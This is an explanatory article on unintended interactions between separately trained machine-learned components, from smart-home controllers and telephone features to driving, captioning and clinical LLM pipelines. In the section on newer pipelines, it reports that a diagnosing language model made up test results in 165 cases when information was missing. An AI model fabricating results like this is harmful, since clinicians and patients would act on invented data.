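# Interactions between machine-learned components in autonomous systems: shared environments, shared resources and how to detect them

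## What an interaction between learned components is

An autonomous machine, such as a driverless car or a warehouse robot, usually runs many machine-learned models at once. One team trains a model to find traffic lights in camera images, another trains a model to predict where pedestrians will walk, and each team tests its model on its own data. When the models run together, they can affect one another, and the machine may do things that didn't happen when each model was tested alone. Software engineers call such an effect a feature interaction, and they first studied it systematically in telephone networks in the early 1990s.

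*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes a simpler case than a car: a home with a heater, a ceiling fan and automatic windows, each under its own controller. Suppose the heater runs whenever the room is below 21 °C, the fan starts when the air has been still for a while, and a window opens when the air is stale. Each controller will pass if an engineer tests it without the other two. But when all three operate in the house on a winter evening, a window opens, the fan pushes heated air towards it, the temperature drops, and the heater keeps running. None of the devices has malfunctioned or sent a message to another; they affect each other only through the moving air.

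To predict this from the heater's description, an engineer would need a model of the physics of the airflow, the layout of the house and the behaviour of every other device in it. Kästner and colleagues call such a model clearly unrealistic in practice, and add that even with one, the engineer could reason only about the house as a whole, never about the heater alone. They quote the requirements researcher Michael Jackson's statement that "the physical world has no compositionality", which means that knowing what each part does by itself is not enough to predict what the parts will do together.

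### Interactions and faults

Here, a component is a part of a system that someone builds and tests separately. A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data. A specification is a statement that determines, for any input, whether a component's output is correct. An interaction is behaviour that two or more components produce together and that their separate descriptions and tests did not predict.

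An ordinary fault is different from an interaction. If the heater's thermometer reads three degrees low, the heater will overheat the room even with the fan off and the window shut. Testing the heater alone will reveal the problem, and the heater is the part to repair. But the winter draught stops as soon as somebody switches off the fan or shuts the window, and it is not obvious which of the three controllers should change.

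*Feature interaction* (Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh, 2008) reserves the term for problems between components that each meet their requirements in isolation. Dependence alone doesn't count under this definition, since a component that needs another's output will predictably fail when that output is missing.

Sometimes an interaction can be measured as a number. Kolesnikov, Apel and colleagues (2017), in *On the Relation of External and Internal Feature Interactions*, give the invented example of an audio streaming service that can serve 100 listeners at once. Compressing the stream costs it 15 listeners, and so does encrypting it. With both switched on, the separate costs predict 70 listeners, but the service manages 80, because compressed data take less time to encrypt:

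100 − 15 − 15 + 10 = 80

The +10 is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that remains after subtracting the sum of the separate effects. In this example it is beneficial, but most writers on the subject assume that interactions are bad. Zave (1999) criticises this assumption in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* and counts enabling good interactions as part of managing them.

### Telephone features

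From the 1960s on, computer-controlled switches made it possible to add functions to the basic telephone call. Call waiting sounds a tone during a conversation so that the subscriber can switch to a second caller. Call forwarding on busy sends the second caller to another number. Each works well alone, but they conflict when a subscriber who has both gets another call while on the phone. The network can either sound the tone or forward the call, so one of the features must fail. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) use this as their first example in *Feature Interaction*, then give a harder one in which the features belong to different people. Anna blocks her outgoing calls to Carl, and Ben forwards his calls to Carl when he is busy. If Anna rings Ben while he is talking, the network must either connect her to Carl despite her block or break Ben's forwarding. Checking either subscriber's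 settings alone would not reveal this conflict.

The telephone industry was badly placed to examine all its features together because, as Kästner and colleagues recount, the features sat in hardware from many manufacturers, spread over the networks of several providers. Researchers began a series of workshops on feature interactions in 1992. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, took eight common features and found documented interactions in 20 of the 28 possible pairs, 37 interactions in all.

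### How a system fails when every part is correct

Requirements engineers have a compact way of writing down what went wrong in the house:

D, S ⊨ R

R is the requirement, something that should be true of the world. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines it as a condition over phenomena of the environment, as distinct from the machine. S is the specification of what the machine must do. D is the set of environment assumptions, which are the things the builder takes for granted about the world or about other components. The sign ⊨ means that whenever everything on its left is true, the right side is also true. The idea grew out of work that Zave and Jackson began publishing in 1992.

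For the heater, R could be "the room stays near 21 °C", S "the heater runs whenever the temperature is below 21 °C", and D "a running heater warms the room faster than the room loses heat". D is true when the windows are shut, so the guarantee holds. If a window is open and the fan blows towards it, D is false and the formula no longer guarantees R, even though the heater still satisfies S.

Many things can make D false, including the weather. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software kept some of the braking devices off until sensors detected either weight on both main landing gears or fast-turning wheels, as signs that the plane was on the ground. The plane touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the water. For several seconds the software, working as specified, treated the plane as still flying. The plane ran off the end of the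 runway, and two people died. In an interaction like the one in the house, another component makes D false.

Nhlabatsi and colleagues set out the two-component case (they write W where the formula above has D):

D₁, S₁ ⊨ R₁

D₂, S₂ ⊨ R₂

Together the two components should deliver both R₁ and R₂. This follows logically if D₁ and D₂ are both true, but the two sets of assumptions may concern the same part of the world, and one component may then make the other's assumptions false. In one of their examples, a home security system records intruders on a video recorder, and an entertainment system uses the same recorder for the news from seven to eight. A burglar who breaks in at half past seven is not filmed, because the security system's D included the assumption that the recorder is free, and the entertainment system made that assumption false.

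The scheme has a gap, which they acknowledge with an example from Hall's work on email. One feature forwards every message sent to a group address to all the group's members. Another answers incoming mail with a note that its owner is on holiday. The holiday note goes back to the group address, which forwards it to everyone, including the absent owner, whose mailbox answers again, and the cycle repeats endlessly. Both features meet their own requirements, but together they violate a third, which belongs to neither feature, that mail should not multiply forever. So checking R₁ and R₂ is not enough, and somebody also has to state what the whole system must not do.

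### What changes when the components are learned

All of this applies to ordinary software. Learned components make it harder, mainly because S goes missing.

Kästner and colleagues compare a learned system with a program that computes taxes. One part of the tax program works out income, another works out deductions, and another prints the return. Each part has a right answer for any input, so an engineer who finds a wrong return can check the parts in turn to find the faulty one. If every part is right for the inputs it receives, the return is right. Nobody would accept a tax program that was right for only 98 percent of taxpayers, but 98 percent may be excellent for a learned model. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, gives the example of a function that turns speech into text. Its documentation can state the purpose, "return the text spoken within the audio file", but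 that hardly establishes when an output is correct or good enough. Developers judge such a model by its average performance on a set of test data.

Models' average accuracies cannot be combined the way specifications can, because the result depends on whether the models' errors fall on the same cases. Suppose an upstream model feeds its output to a downstream model, and each is right on 95 percent of its test inputs. Both are right 95 percent of the time if their errors fall on the same cases, but only 90 percent of the time if their errors never coincide. For ten such models the range is 50 to 95 percent, and the system's place in that range cannot be worked out from the ten separate scores. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that a downstream model stays as accurate when it receives another model's outputs instead of its own test data. All the models being right is also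 not the same as the system being right. A downstream model can make up for an upstream error, and in one image-captioning system, correcting the upstream model made some captions worse.

In the formula's terms, the developer of a learned component has a test score in place of S, and D includes an assumption such as "the inputs will resemble the training data". Few people could state that assumption in full, and any other component that alters the inputs can make it false.

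Kästner and colleagues concede that even for ordinary software, most specifications are informal, partial or never written. The difference, in their view, is that engineers could in principle write one when asked, and can argue about blame on that basis. It's unclear what they would write for "recognise a pedestrian".

### The scale of the problem in one driving system

Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, shows how many components may be involved. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, searched the source code of version 5.0 for model files, sorted them by hand and counted 28 learned models, for recognising traffic lights, finding lanes, detecting obstacles and predicting how other road users will move. (Kästner and colleagues cite this study for a figure of 18, but the study itself reports 28.)

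Twenty-eight models form 378 pairs, 3,276 triples and 268,435,456 subsets of any size. Testing every subset for one minute each would take about 510 years. Even 18 models form 153 pairs, 816 triples and 262,144 subsets, which is still far too many to test carefully.

These figures are upper limits, and probably loose ones. Some of Apollo's models are alternatives. For example, developers choose one of four camera-based obstacle detectors in a configuration file, so the four do not normally run together. Many other combinations will have no joint effect. In Kolesnikov and colleagues' invented streaming service, which has five optional features, only 3 of the 26 possible combinations interact. But interactions are not always rare: 20 of the 28 pairs of Griffeth's telephone features interact. The number of combinations determines the size of the search, but it is a poor guide to how many interactions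 there are.

The number of models can also change between versions. According to *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of driving software, Apollo 5.0 had separate models for laser scanners with 16, 64 and 128 beams, while Apollo 9.0 processes laser-scanner data with an adapted CenterPoint network. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) still classes Apollo as modular, rather than as a system that uses a single model to turn raw sensor data into driving commands. In *Towards ML-Integration and Training Patterns for AI-Enabled Systems*, Peldszus, Knopp and colleagues (2025) think that the perception part of a robot or car can easily contain more than 30 models. The open-source projects they examined mostly appeared to train each model independently.

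### Three channels and one suggestion

Learned components can affect one another through three channels.

- **Passed outputs.** In Apollo the model that locates traffic lights hands its results to the models that recognise their colour. Links can be less direct than that: the lane models' output goes into calibrating the camera, and the software uses the calibration to correct what the obstacle detector reports.
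- **The physical world.** One component changes something that another measures or acts on, as the fan and the window do to the heater's room. The components need not share a computer, or a manufacturer.
- **Shared resources.** Components draw on the same limited supply, such as processor time, memory, electricity or a person's attention, and one of them gets too little or gets it too late.

Kästner and colleagues describe two kinds of list that could help engineers find such interactions before they switch the system on, neither of which needs a full specification. A goal model lists what each component should achieve, and comparing entries may reveal that heating and opening windows work against each other. A resource model lists what each component consumes or controls, and may reveal that two components need the same power supply. With learned components, they write, developers "may be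 able to reason to some degree" about goals and resources, and perhaps about weak specifications, and so detect certain kinds of possible interaction, especially where models interact through the environment or shared resources. They do not single out cases where one model's output is passed to another. Because even weak specifications of learned components are so hard to write, they suggest that system design "might be a more promising solution", by which they mean isolating components from one another and deciding in advance what the system does when their outputs conflict.

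They offer this as a commentary and have not tested it experimentally. A test would require writing down the goals and resources of real components before they run together, using these to list the pairs expected to interact, and then checking which of the actual interactions were on the list. The test should also count the harmless pairs on the list, because a method that flags all 378 pairs in Apollo would miss no pairwise interaction but would give Apollo's developers no useful information.

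## How a better model can make the next one worse

When one model's output is another model's input, changing the upstream model also changes the input to the downstream model. A more accurate upstream model often improves the whole system, but sometimes it makes the system worse, for reasons that are not obvious.

### A captioning system with three models

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examines a system that captions photographs using three models, which its developers trained separately. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image, each with a confidence score. A language model, which never receives the image, turns those words into 500 likely sentences. A reranker then compares the sentences with the image and picks one.

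The system captioned one photograph "a blender sitting on top of a cake", though the photograph showed no blender. The detector had listed one with a score of only 0.57. The language model built an odd sentence around the word and ranked it 108th among its 500, but the reranker chose it anyway. Any of the three models could have prevented the caption, so it is hard to say which one to repair.

Another photograph shows a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector also listed a computer, which wasn't there, and the caption was "a teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The researchers then removed the computer from the word list and gave full confidence to everything that was in the picture. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. Nushi and colleagues think the language model rates a bear in glasses as unlikely, and so adds a person to wear them.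 The detector had originally given "glasses" a score of only 0.63, and Kästner and colleagues suggest that the correction gave the word more weight.

To find out how much such cases matter, Nushi and colleagues paid crowd workers to correct each model's output for 1,000 photographs. They fed the corrections back into the system and asked workers to rate the resulting captions.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
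|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, both alone and when added to the object corrections. The differences were 7 and 11 photographs in 1,000, which could be noise in the ratings. A real effect is plausible, though, because the language model often couldn't form a sensible sentence from the corrected verbs and in one case produced "a woman holding an office".

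On average, the gains from correcting the three models nearly add up. Separately, the corrections gain 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points. Adding these gains predicts 85.3 percent for all three together, and the system reached 86.9. Calculated as in the audio-streaming example, the interaction is +1.6 points, which looks harmless, but averaging over 1,000 photographs hides the damage in individual cases like the teddy bear.

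### Self-defeating improvements

Nushi and colleagues left the later models unchanged when they corrected an earlier one. An engineer might reply that the later models only need retraining on the better input. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that retraining is not always enough. They call an upgrade a self-defeating improvement if the new upstream model does better on its own test, but at least one downstream model does worse on its own test even after retraining. With v for the upstream model, w for the downstream model and a dash for the new versions:

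loss of v′ ≤ loss of v, but loss of w′ > loss of w

Loss is a measure of error, so lower is better. The tests and the training method for w stay the same throughout.

To explain how this can happen, Wu and colleagues compare the downstream model with three better ones that nobody actually has:

- the ideal model, which makes as few errors as any model could on this task;
- the best model that has to work from v's output;
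- the best model that has to work from v's output and is also of the type the developers chose, such as one that can only separate two classes with a straight line.

The distance between the actual model and the ideal one then splits into three parts:

actual − ideal = (best with v − ideal) + (best of its type − best with v) + (actual − best of its type)

The brackets are the upstream error, the approximation error and the estimation error. Suppose the actual model errs on 9 percent of cases, the ideal model on 2 percent, the best model with v on 5 percent and the best model of its type on 6 percent. The upstream error is then 3 points, the approximation error 1 and the estimation error 3. If an upgrade cuts the upstream error to 1 point but raises the estimation error to 6, the actual model will err on 10 percent of cases instead of 9.

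The upstream error grows when the new model drops information that the next model needs. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that tells cats from dogs. It may improve by representing all dogs in the same way, but this removes the information that a downstream model needs to tell breeds apart.

The approximation error grows when the upstream model's output contains the necessary information but the downstream model is too simple to use it. In one of the paper's illustrations, the upstream model places each example as a point on a plane, and the downstream model divides the points into two classes with a straight line. The new upstream model puts the points closer to their true positions, but separating the classes at those positions takes a curved boundary.

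The estimation error grows when the downstream model could use the better input but would need more training data to learn how. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can draw curved boundaries but is trained on only six labelled examples.

### Errors that cancel

A better model can also make the next one worse when there are two upstream models. Suppose one model estimates the distance to the car ahead and another estimates the distance to a cyclist, both from the same camera. A downstream model uses the two estimates to work out the gap between the car and the cyclist. On a bumpy road the camera tilts up or down, and for simplicity we assume each tilt shifts both estimates by the same two metres.

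| | Car | Cyclist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distances | 30 m | 22 m | 8 m |
| Neither model corrected, camera tilts up | 32 m | 24 m | 8 m |
| Neither model corrected, camera tilts down | 28 m | 20 m | 8 m |
| Car model corrected, camera tilts up | 30 m | 24 m | 6 m |
| Car model corrected, camera tilts down | 30 m | 20 m | 10 m |

At first both models are wrong by two metres, but their errors cancel, so the gap is exactly right. Then the car model's team corrects for the tilt, which removes that model's error but makes the gap wrong by two metres.

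Retraining the downstream model will not help. If the cyclist model outputs 24 metres, the true distance is either 22 or 26, and the downstream model's input doesn't determine which. If both tilts are equally common and cyclists are equally likely to be at any distance, no rule for computing the gap has an average error below two metres. The computed gap will be exact again only when somebody corrects the cyclist model too.

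Wu and colleagues call the loss from such a mismatch the upstream compatibility error. The old car model worked best with a cyclist model that had the same tilt error, but the new car model works best with one that has no tilt error. They also describe the reverse case, in which an upgrade makes two upstream models always agree, so the downstream model loses the information that their disagreements provided. Models with related targets often make related errors, so both cases are plausible even though Wu and colleagues admit they may sound contrived. They give the example of one model that predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement and another that predicts whether the user will buy the product, which requires clicking first.

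The general name for this dependence is entanglement. Wu and colleagues quote the slogan "changing anything changes everything" from a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues on maintaining machine-learning systems.

### Finding cars and pedestrians from two cameras

Wu and colleagues also measured the effect in a system that could be part of a driverless car. They used KITTI, a public collection of street scenes recorded from a car. An upstream model compares the images from two cameras mounted side by side and estimates the disparity of each pixel, which is how far a point shifts between the two images. Near points shift a lot and distant points only a little:

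depth = C / disparity

where C is a constant of the cameras. A fixed program turns the depths into a cloud of points in space. Two downstream models, one for cars and one for pedestrians, then use the points and the images to find their targets.

The old disparity model was trained to minimise depth error, and the new one to minimise disparity error. The test also measured disparity error, which fell from 1.28 to 1.21. Wu and colleagues then retrained the detectors, using two designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet. The scores below are average precision for 3D boxes, from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

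| Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model | Perfect disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

The largest drop, almost seven points, is in Point-RCNN's pedestrian detection. Wu and colleagues list it among their results but discuss only Frustum PointNet's pedestrian scores, which hardly change when the boxes are scored in three dimensions and fall from 50.49 to 48.29 when they are scored from above.

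Car detection and pedestrian detection get worse for different reasons. Because depth is C divided by disparity, the same small disparity error moves a point 40 metres away about sixteen times as far as a point 10 metres away. A model that minimises depth error therefore has to be especially accurate about distant points. The old model's disparity error is 1.32 within 20 metres and about 1.1 beyond, while the new model's is about 1.2 at every distance. (The caption to these figures is reversed, but the figures and the main text agree.) Most of the cars are fairly far away, where the new model is less accurate, so car detection gets worse because of upstream error.

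The new model was better only by disparity error. The old model had learned to minimise depth error, and might well have done better by that measure. But a team that tests its model on disparity error would have seen an improvement and released it.

Pedestrian detection did not improve, even though the test counts only people within 20 metres, where the new disparity model is more accurate. The detectors had learned from pedestrians at all distances, and the distant ones were noisier with the new model. Wu and colleagues suspected that these noisy examples made it harder to learn to recognise even nearby pedestrians, so they retrained the detectors without any pedestrians beyond 20 metres. Detection was then better with the new disparity model than with the old one, at 34.20 against 30.53 for Point-RCNN and 46.14 against 44.10 for Frustum PointNet. They conclude that the cause was approximation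 or estimation error, though the experiment doesn't show which.

For Point-RCNN, this only brought the score back to 34.20, roughly what it was before the disparity model changed. Frustum PointNet, however, finished about three points better than it started.

The scores have no margins of error, so the drop of about one point in car detection may be partly chance, although it appears in both designs. Perfect disparity would help a great deal in every case, but smaller improvements in disparity could make the results worse.

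### Newer pipelines

Both studies used models that are now old, but researchers found similar effects in 2025 and 2026. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) split the diagnosis of abdominal pain among three language models. One requested tests, one interpreted the laboratory values and one named the disease. They scored eight models on each job and combined the best model for each. On 1,190 real cases, this combination was right 67.65 percent of the time, while the best other combination was right 77.39 percent of the time.

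Much of the gap comes from replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the winning test-requester, GPT-4o, which lowered accuracy from 73.19 to 67.65 percent with the other two models fixed. GPT-4o had won on the share of recommended kinds of test that a model requests, divided by the number of tests it requests. This score favors models that request few tests. To guard against that, Bedi and colleagues had required a share above 0.5, which GPT-4o met when it did all three jobs alone. In the pipeline, its share was 0.46, compared with 0.80 for Claude. In 165 cases, the diagnosing model lacked information and made up test results.

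Bedi and colleagues mostly blame poor compatibility between the models, but their results point at least as much to the test-requester itself. The seven systems with GPT-4o in that role scored between 67.39 and 71.93 percent, and the four with Claude scored between 73.19 and 76.22 percent. In Wu and colleagues' terms, this looks mainly like upstream error, caused by a test that rewarded the wrong thing.

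Adding an upstream model, rather than replacing one, can also make the next model worse. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of putting a noise-removal model in front of four speech recognisers, using 500 mock medical consultations. Error rates rose in all 40 combinations of recogniser and noise condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. The noise remover had learned to make recordings sound good to people, and it may remove details that recognisers use.

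The result doesn't hold for all such models. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) tested enhancement models on speech recorded inside scanners. One model lowered the error rate in 11 of 15 comparisons. On one set of recordings, another model raised the error rate of the recogniser Qwen3 from 6.29 to 10.02 percent. Whisper's fell from 11.35 to 9.62 percent, but that change was within the margin of error. A score for the enhancement model alone can't predict both results.

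Driving research has also found that a model's effect depends on the component it is paired with. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested several models that predict the movements of other road users, pairing each with the same planning programs. A large predictor called MTR was off by 0.60 metres on average, and a version with 86 percent fewer parameters by 0.64. With one planner, the large version led to worse driving, scoring 0.818 against 0.850, and to collisions in four scenes against one, out of only 50. With a simpler planner, the two versions scored the same, as did a crude predictor that ignores the road layout and extrapolates from current movement.

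Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that predictions which jump from moment to moment can disrupt a planner even if they are accurate on average. This may explain the trouble they had with other predictors, but MTR's predictions were slightly steadier than those of its small version. Perfect predictions still gave the best driving score with both planners.

Engineers who build on language models face the same problem whenever a new version comes out. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research assistants, reports results for the same models in different agent programs, the software that prompts a model and carries out its actions. On coding tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5 raised the ReAct agent's score from 46.2 to 55.0 but lowered Smolagents Coder's from 39.6 to 30.9. The margins of error overlap within each pair, but the two changes differ by 17.5 points, which is probably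 too much to be chance. *AstaBench* suggests that GPT-5's training may have suited it to the common ReAct style of working and made it less adaptable to others.

A new version can also be better overall and still fail where the old one succeeded. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines language models that judge whether a search result is relevant. Qwen 3.0 got wrong 22.6 percent of the judgements that Qwen 2.5 had got right. A downstream component that depends on those cases can perform worse after the upgrade, even if the new model is more accurate on average.

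Sometimes a team's system gets worse even though the team has changed nothing. In interviews for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers of programming agents said that a provider's update could make their whole system better or worse overnight. Rules they had written to make up for an old model's weaknesses then held the new one back. This resembles the gap example, in which one part's errors had suited another's.

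A stronger upstream model can make mistakes that do more harm downstream. In systems that look up documents before answering, *The Distracting Effect* (2025) confirms that irrelevant passages from strong search models mislead the answering model more than those from weak ones, presumably because they look more relevant. In *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a model that chose repairs for a failing agent became much better at the agent's tasks after further training. But its choices then suited the original agent so badly that 77 to 84 percent of the benefit of choosing repairs was lost.

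Choosing good components can still improve a system. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) describes a method that takes a system's modules one at a time and assigns each the model that seems to do best there. The resulting systems outperformed those that used a single model throughout. It is still unclear how often a better component makes the whole system worse, because researchers mostly report the cases they find interesting.

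### What a list of goals and resources would have missed

Listing the components' goals and resources beforehand would not have revealed the problem in these cases. The captioning system's components name what is in the picture, write plausible sentences and choose the best match, and these goals support one another. The driving system's components estimate disparity, find cars and find pedestrians, and these goals don't conflict either. Nor did the harm come from a shortage of processor time, memory or anything else that a resource list would contain.

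A more basic problem is that the lists would be the same before and after the upgrade, because both disparity models have the same goal, read the same images and produce the same kind of output. An engineer would have to draw the same conclusions about both from the lists, even though Point-RCNN scores almost seven points lower in pedestrian detection with one than with the other. A list of which model feeds which would at least show that the disparity model and Point-RCNN are connected, but it would show the same connection for every upgrade that helps.

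More detailed goals might have exposed some cases. If the list had put "minimise the average disparity error" next to "find cars, most of which are far away", a careful reader could have suspected a problem. A test-requester whose score rewards asking for few tests could have raised the same suspicion. But the reader would probably still have missed the pedestrian case, because the new disparity model was better at the distances that mattered and the harm came through the training examples. Cancelling errors are even harder to spot, because an engineer has to know on which inputs each model is wrong and in which direction, and developers learn that by running the models on the same inputs. The goals "estimate the distance to the car" and "estimate the distance to the cyclist" would be worded the same whether or not the two models shared a tilt error.

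## Controllers that act on the same physical quantity

An engineer can find the connection in the software when one model supplies another's input, but not when components affect one another through the physical world, as the heater, fan and window do in the winter draught. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) lists humidity, temperature, motion and light as quantities through which household devices interact. A robot's arms and legs interact through the body they share, and cars interact through the space between them on the road.

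Two components may push the same quantity in opposite directions, as a heater and a cooler do in one room. One component may also trigger another. For example, if a heater warms a room past 30 °C, a window controller may respond by opening the window. The controller has read the temperature correctly and works as designed, but nobody intended the heater to cause the window to open.

In other cases, one component affects what another senses. A door controller may be designed on the assumption that any motion in the hall means somebody has come home. This assumption fails once the household buys a robot vacuum cleaner, because the motion sensor accurately detects the vacuum's motion too.

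### A heater and a cooler with different targets

Suppose a room has a heater with a target of r₁ = 22 °C and a cooler with a target of r₂ = 20 °C. Each uses integral control, which means it sets its output in proportion to its accumulated error. The heater therefore keeps raising its output while the room is below 22 °C, and the cooler does the same while the room is above 20 °C. Engineers use integral control because a controller working alone stops adjusting only when the temperature is exactly on target.

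Let T be the room temperature, u₁ the heat that the heater adds and u₂ the heat that the cooler removes. The gains k₁ and k₂ determine how strongly each device responds to an error:

rate of change of u₁ = k₁(r₁ − T)

rate of change of u₂ = k₂(T − r₂)

If the weather is steady, the temperature can stay constant only if the net heat, u₁ − u₂, also stays constant. The two outputs must therefore change at the same rate:

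k₁(r₁ − T) = k₂(T − r₂)

T = (k₁r₁ + k₂r₂) / (k₁ + k₂)

The resting temperature is an average of the two targets, weighted by the gains. With equal gains it is 21 °C. Neither device has reached its target at that temperature, so neither stops adjusting. Putting T back into either of the first two equations gives the rate at which both outputs grow:

k₁k₂(r₁ − r₂) / (k₁ + k₂)

The heater adds more and more heat to the room while the cooler removes more and more. Both amounts grow at the same rate, so the increases cancel.

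Suppose both gains are 100 watts per hour for each degree of error, and neither device can exceed 2,000 watts. It is 1 °C outside, and the room loses 25 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outside. The heater is supplying 500 watts and the room is at 21 °C when somebody switches on the cooler.

| Time | Room temperature | Heat added | Heat removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 21 °C | 500 W | 0 W |
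| 5 hours | 21 °C | 1,000 W | 500 W |
| 10 hours | 21 °C | 1,500 W | 1,000 W |
| 15 hours | 21 °C | 2,000 W | 1,500 W |
| Final state | 20 °C | 2,000 W | 1,525 W |

For 15 hours the thermometer shows a steady 21 °C, so a test that checked only the temperature would pass. Then the heater reaches its limit, and the cooler keeps raising its output until the room cools to the cooler's target of 20 °C. A heater alone could hold the room at 20 °C with 475 watts.

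The outputs grow because the controllers respond to accumulated error. Controllers that respond only to the current error would settle at constant outputs, though they would still work against each other. Simple on-off thermostats would both run at full power whenever the room was between 20 and 22 °C.

Anyone who compares the two targets can predict this conflict before switching anything on. Kästner and colleagues mention two remedies, averaging the targets and disabling the cooler while the heater runs. Averaging makes r₁ − r₂ zero, which stops the waste from growing but leaves the opposing output that has already built up. Disabling the cooler removes that output.

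A third remedy is to put the heater's target below the cooler's. If the heater aims for 20 °C and the cooler for 22 °C, r₁ − r₂ is negative, and both outputs fall until one device is off. Building engineers call the gap between the targets a deadband. Controllers do not always keep it wide enough. *One Agent per Zone* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) simulated an office with 15 separately controlled zones and checked every zone every 15 minutes for a year. One set of fixed rules put the heating and cooling targets too close together in 10.5 percent of these checks, and in winter it made the two targets identical in some inner zones.

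Controllers with conflicting targets can perform worse than no feedback control. *Numbers Beat Words* (2026) describes a standard test process with four connected water tanks, in which each controller's pump also affects the level that the other controls. The controllers used fixed formulas, and an automatic procedure tuned each of them separately. When their targets conflicted, the controllers worked against each other and the pump settings swung sharply. They received a penalty score of 28.6, where lower is better, compared with 22.7 for running the pumps without feedback.

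### Experiments in smart homes

Security researchers have studied triggering and corrupted sensing in most detail, because a burglar who gains control of a heater might warm a room until an automated window opens. In *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, Ding and Hu (2018) looked for such routes with IoTMon, a program that analysed 185 official apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home-automation platform. IoTMon extracted each app's trigger (such as "temperature above a threshold") and action (such as "open the window") from its code, and used the app's written description to identify the physical quantities involved. It then linked two apps whenever the action of one could change the quantity that triggers the other.

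IoTMon could use 135 of the apps and found 162 chains between them. Some chains run through shared software settings, such as the home's "away" mode, instead of anything physical. IoTMon flagged 48 chains as risky because they differed from what any single official app does. Ding and Hu checked these by hand and agreed with 37 (77 percent). They did not run the apps in a home, so the study does not establish how many of the 162 possible interactions would occur.

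Ding, Hu and Cheng (2021) tested such predictions with IoTSafe, a system that switched on devices in real rooms and recorded which sensors changed by more than their normal fluctuation. Measuring slow quantities such as temperature required at least two sensor reports, often 15 minutes apart, and testing the largest home took two hours. That home ran 21 apps, and an analysis in the style of IoTMon had predicted 130 physical interactions there.

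| Quantity | Predicted from the software | Predicted and real | Real but not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 56 | 10 | 5 |
| Light | 42 | 4 | 1 |
| Humidity | 20 | 3 | 6 |
| Motion | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Smoke | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Water | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ultraviolet | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 130 | 22 | 17 |

Only 22 of the 130 predictions were right, and the analysis missed 17 of the 39 real interactions. (Ding and colleagues report 91 false predictions, but they subtract all 39 real interactions from the 130, including the 17 that the analysis missed. The correct figure is 108.) Across all seven set-ups they tested, the analysis made 321 predictions, of which 77 were right, and missed 51 real interactions.

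Many of the false predictions came from ignoring the layout of the rooms and the distance between a device and a sensor. Others, such as a supposed link between the heater and the smoke detector, came from similar words. The missed interactions were mostly side effects that no app description mentions, such as a heater lowering a room's humidity or a television affecting a light sensor.

The count of real interactions is probably too low as well. IoTSafe did not test devices that could cause damage, such as locks and sprinklers. It also avoided running two devices in the same room at once if they acted on the same quantity, so it could not directly measure their combined effect.

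Ding and colleagues also used the measurements to predict when a room would get too hot, and reported an accuracy of nearly 96 percent. In the largest home, 55 of 170 temperature readings exceeded the limit of 80 °F (27 °C), and IoTSafe predicted 49 of them (89 percent) in advance. The reported accuracy also includes four warnings that came up to three minutes late.

Early warning matters because a heater keeps affecting the room after it is switched off. In a trial without prediction, the system switched off the heaters about 11 minutes late because the sensor reported so rarely. The room had reached 82.4 °F by then, went on warming to 84 °F (29 °C), and could stay hot for 75 minutes. A controller that reacts only to its sensor's last report can act too late even when it follows its rule exactly.

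*Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (Ozmen, Celik and colleagues, 2021) looked for effects that occur only when several devices act at once. The researchers measured the effects of 14 devices in a house for 30 minutes each and used the data to simulate 39 apps running together. A search program then varied when the devices switched on and looked for violations of safety rules. It found 16, and all 16 occurred again when the researchers recreated the situations in the house.

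Ten of the violations came from one device setting off a sensor that its owner had meant for something else. The robot vacuum cleaner caused five, because its movement unlocked the patio door and triggered the heater, the lights, the television and a phone call to the owner. Three more came from the air conditioner, washing machine and dryer, which together were loud enough to set off a sound sensor. In another, a lamp and a television made the room so bright that an app meant to save electricity in daylight switched the lamp off.

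Ozmen and colleagues estimate that IoTMon and IoTSafe would each have found only 2 of the 16 violations. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since 14 of the violations break rules that Ozmen and colleagues themselves introduced to cover unintended effects. Repeating the 16 in the house also doesn't measure how many others the search missed.

When they moved the television and the light and sound sensors, three of the earlier causes of violations disappeared and two new ones appeared, although the apps and devices were the same. This may be their most useful result for anyone who wants to draw up a list of interactions.

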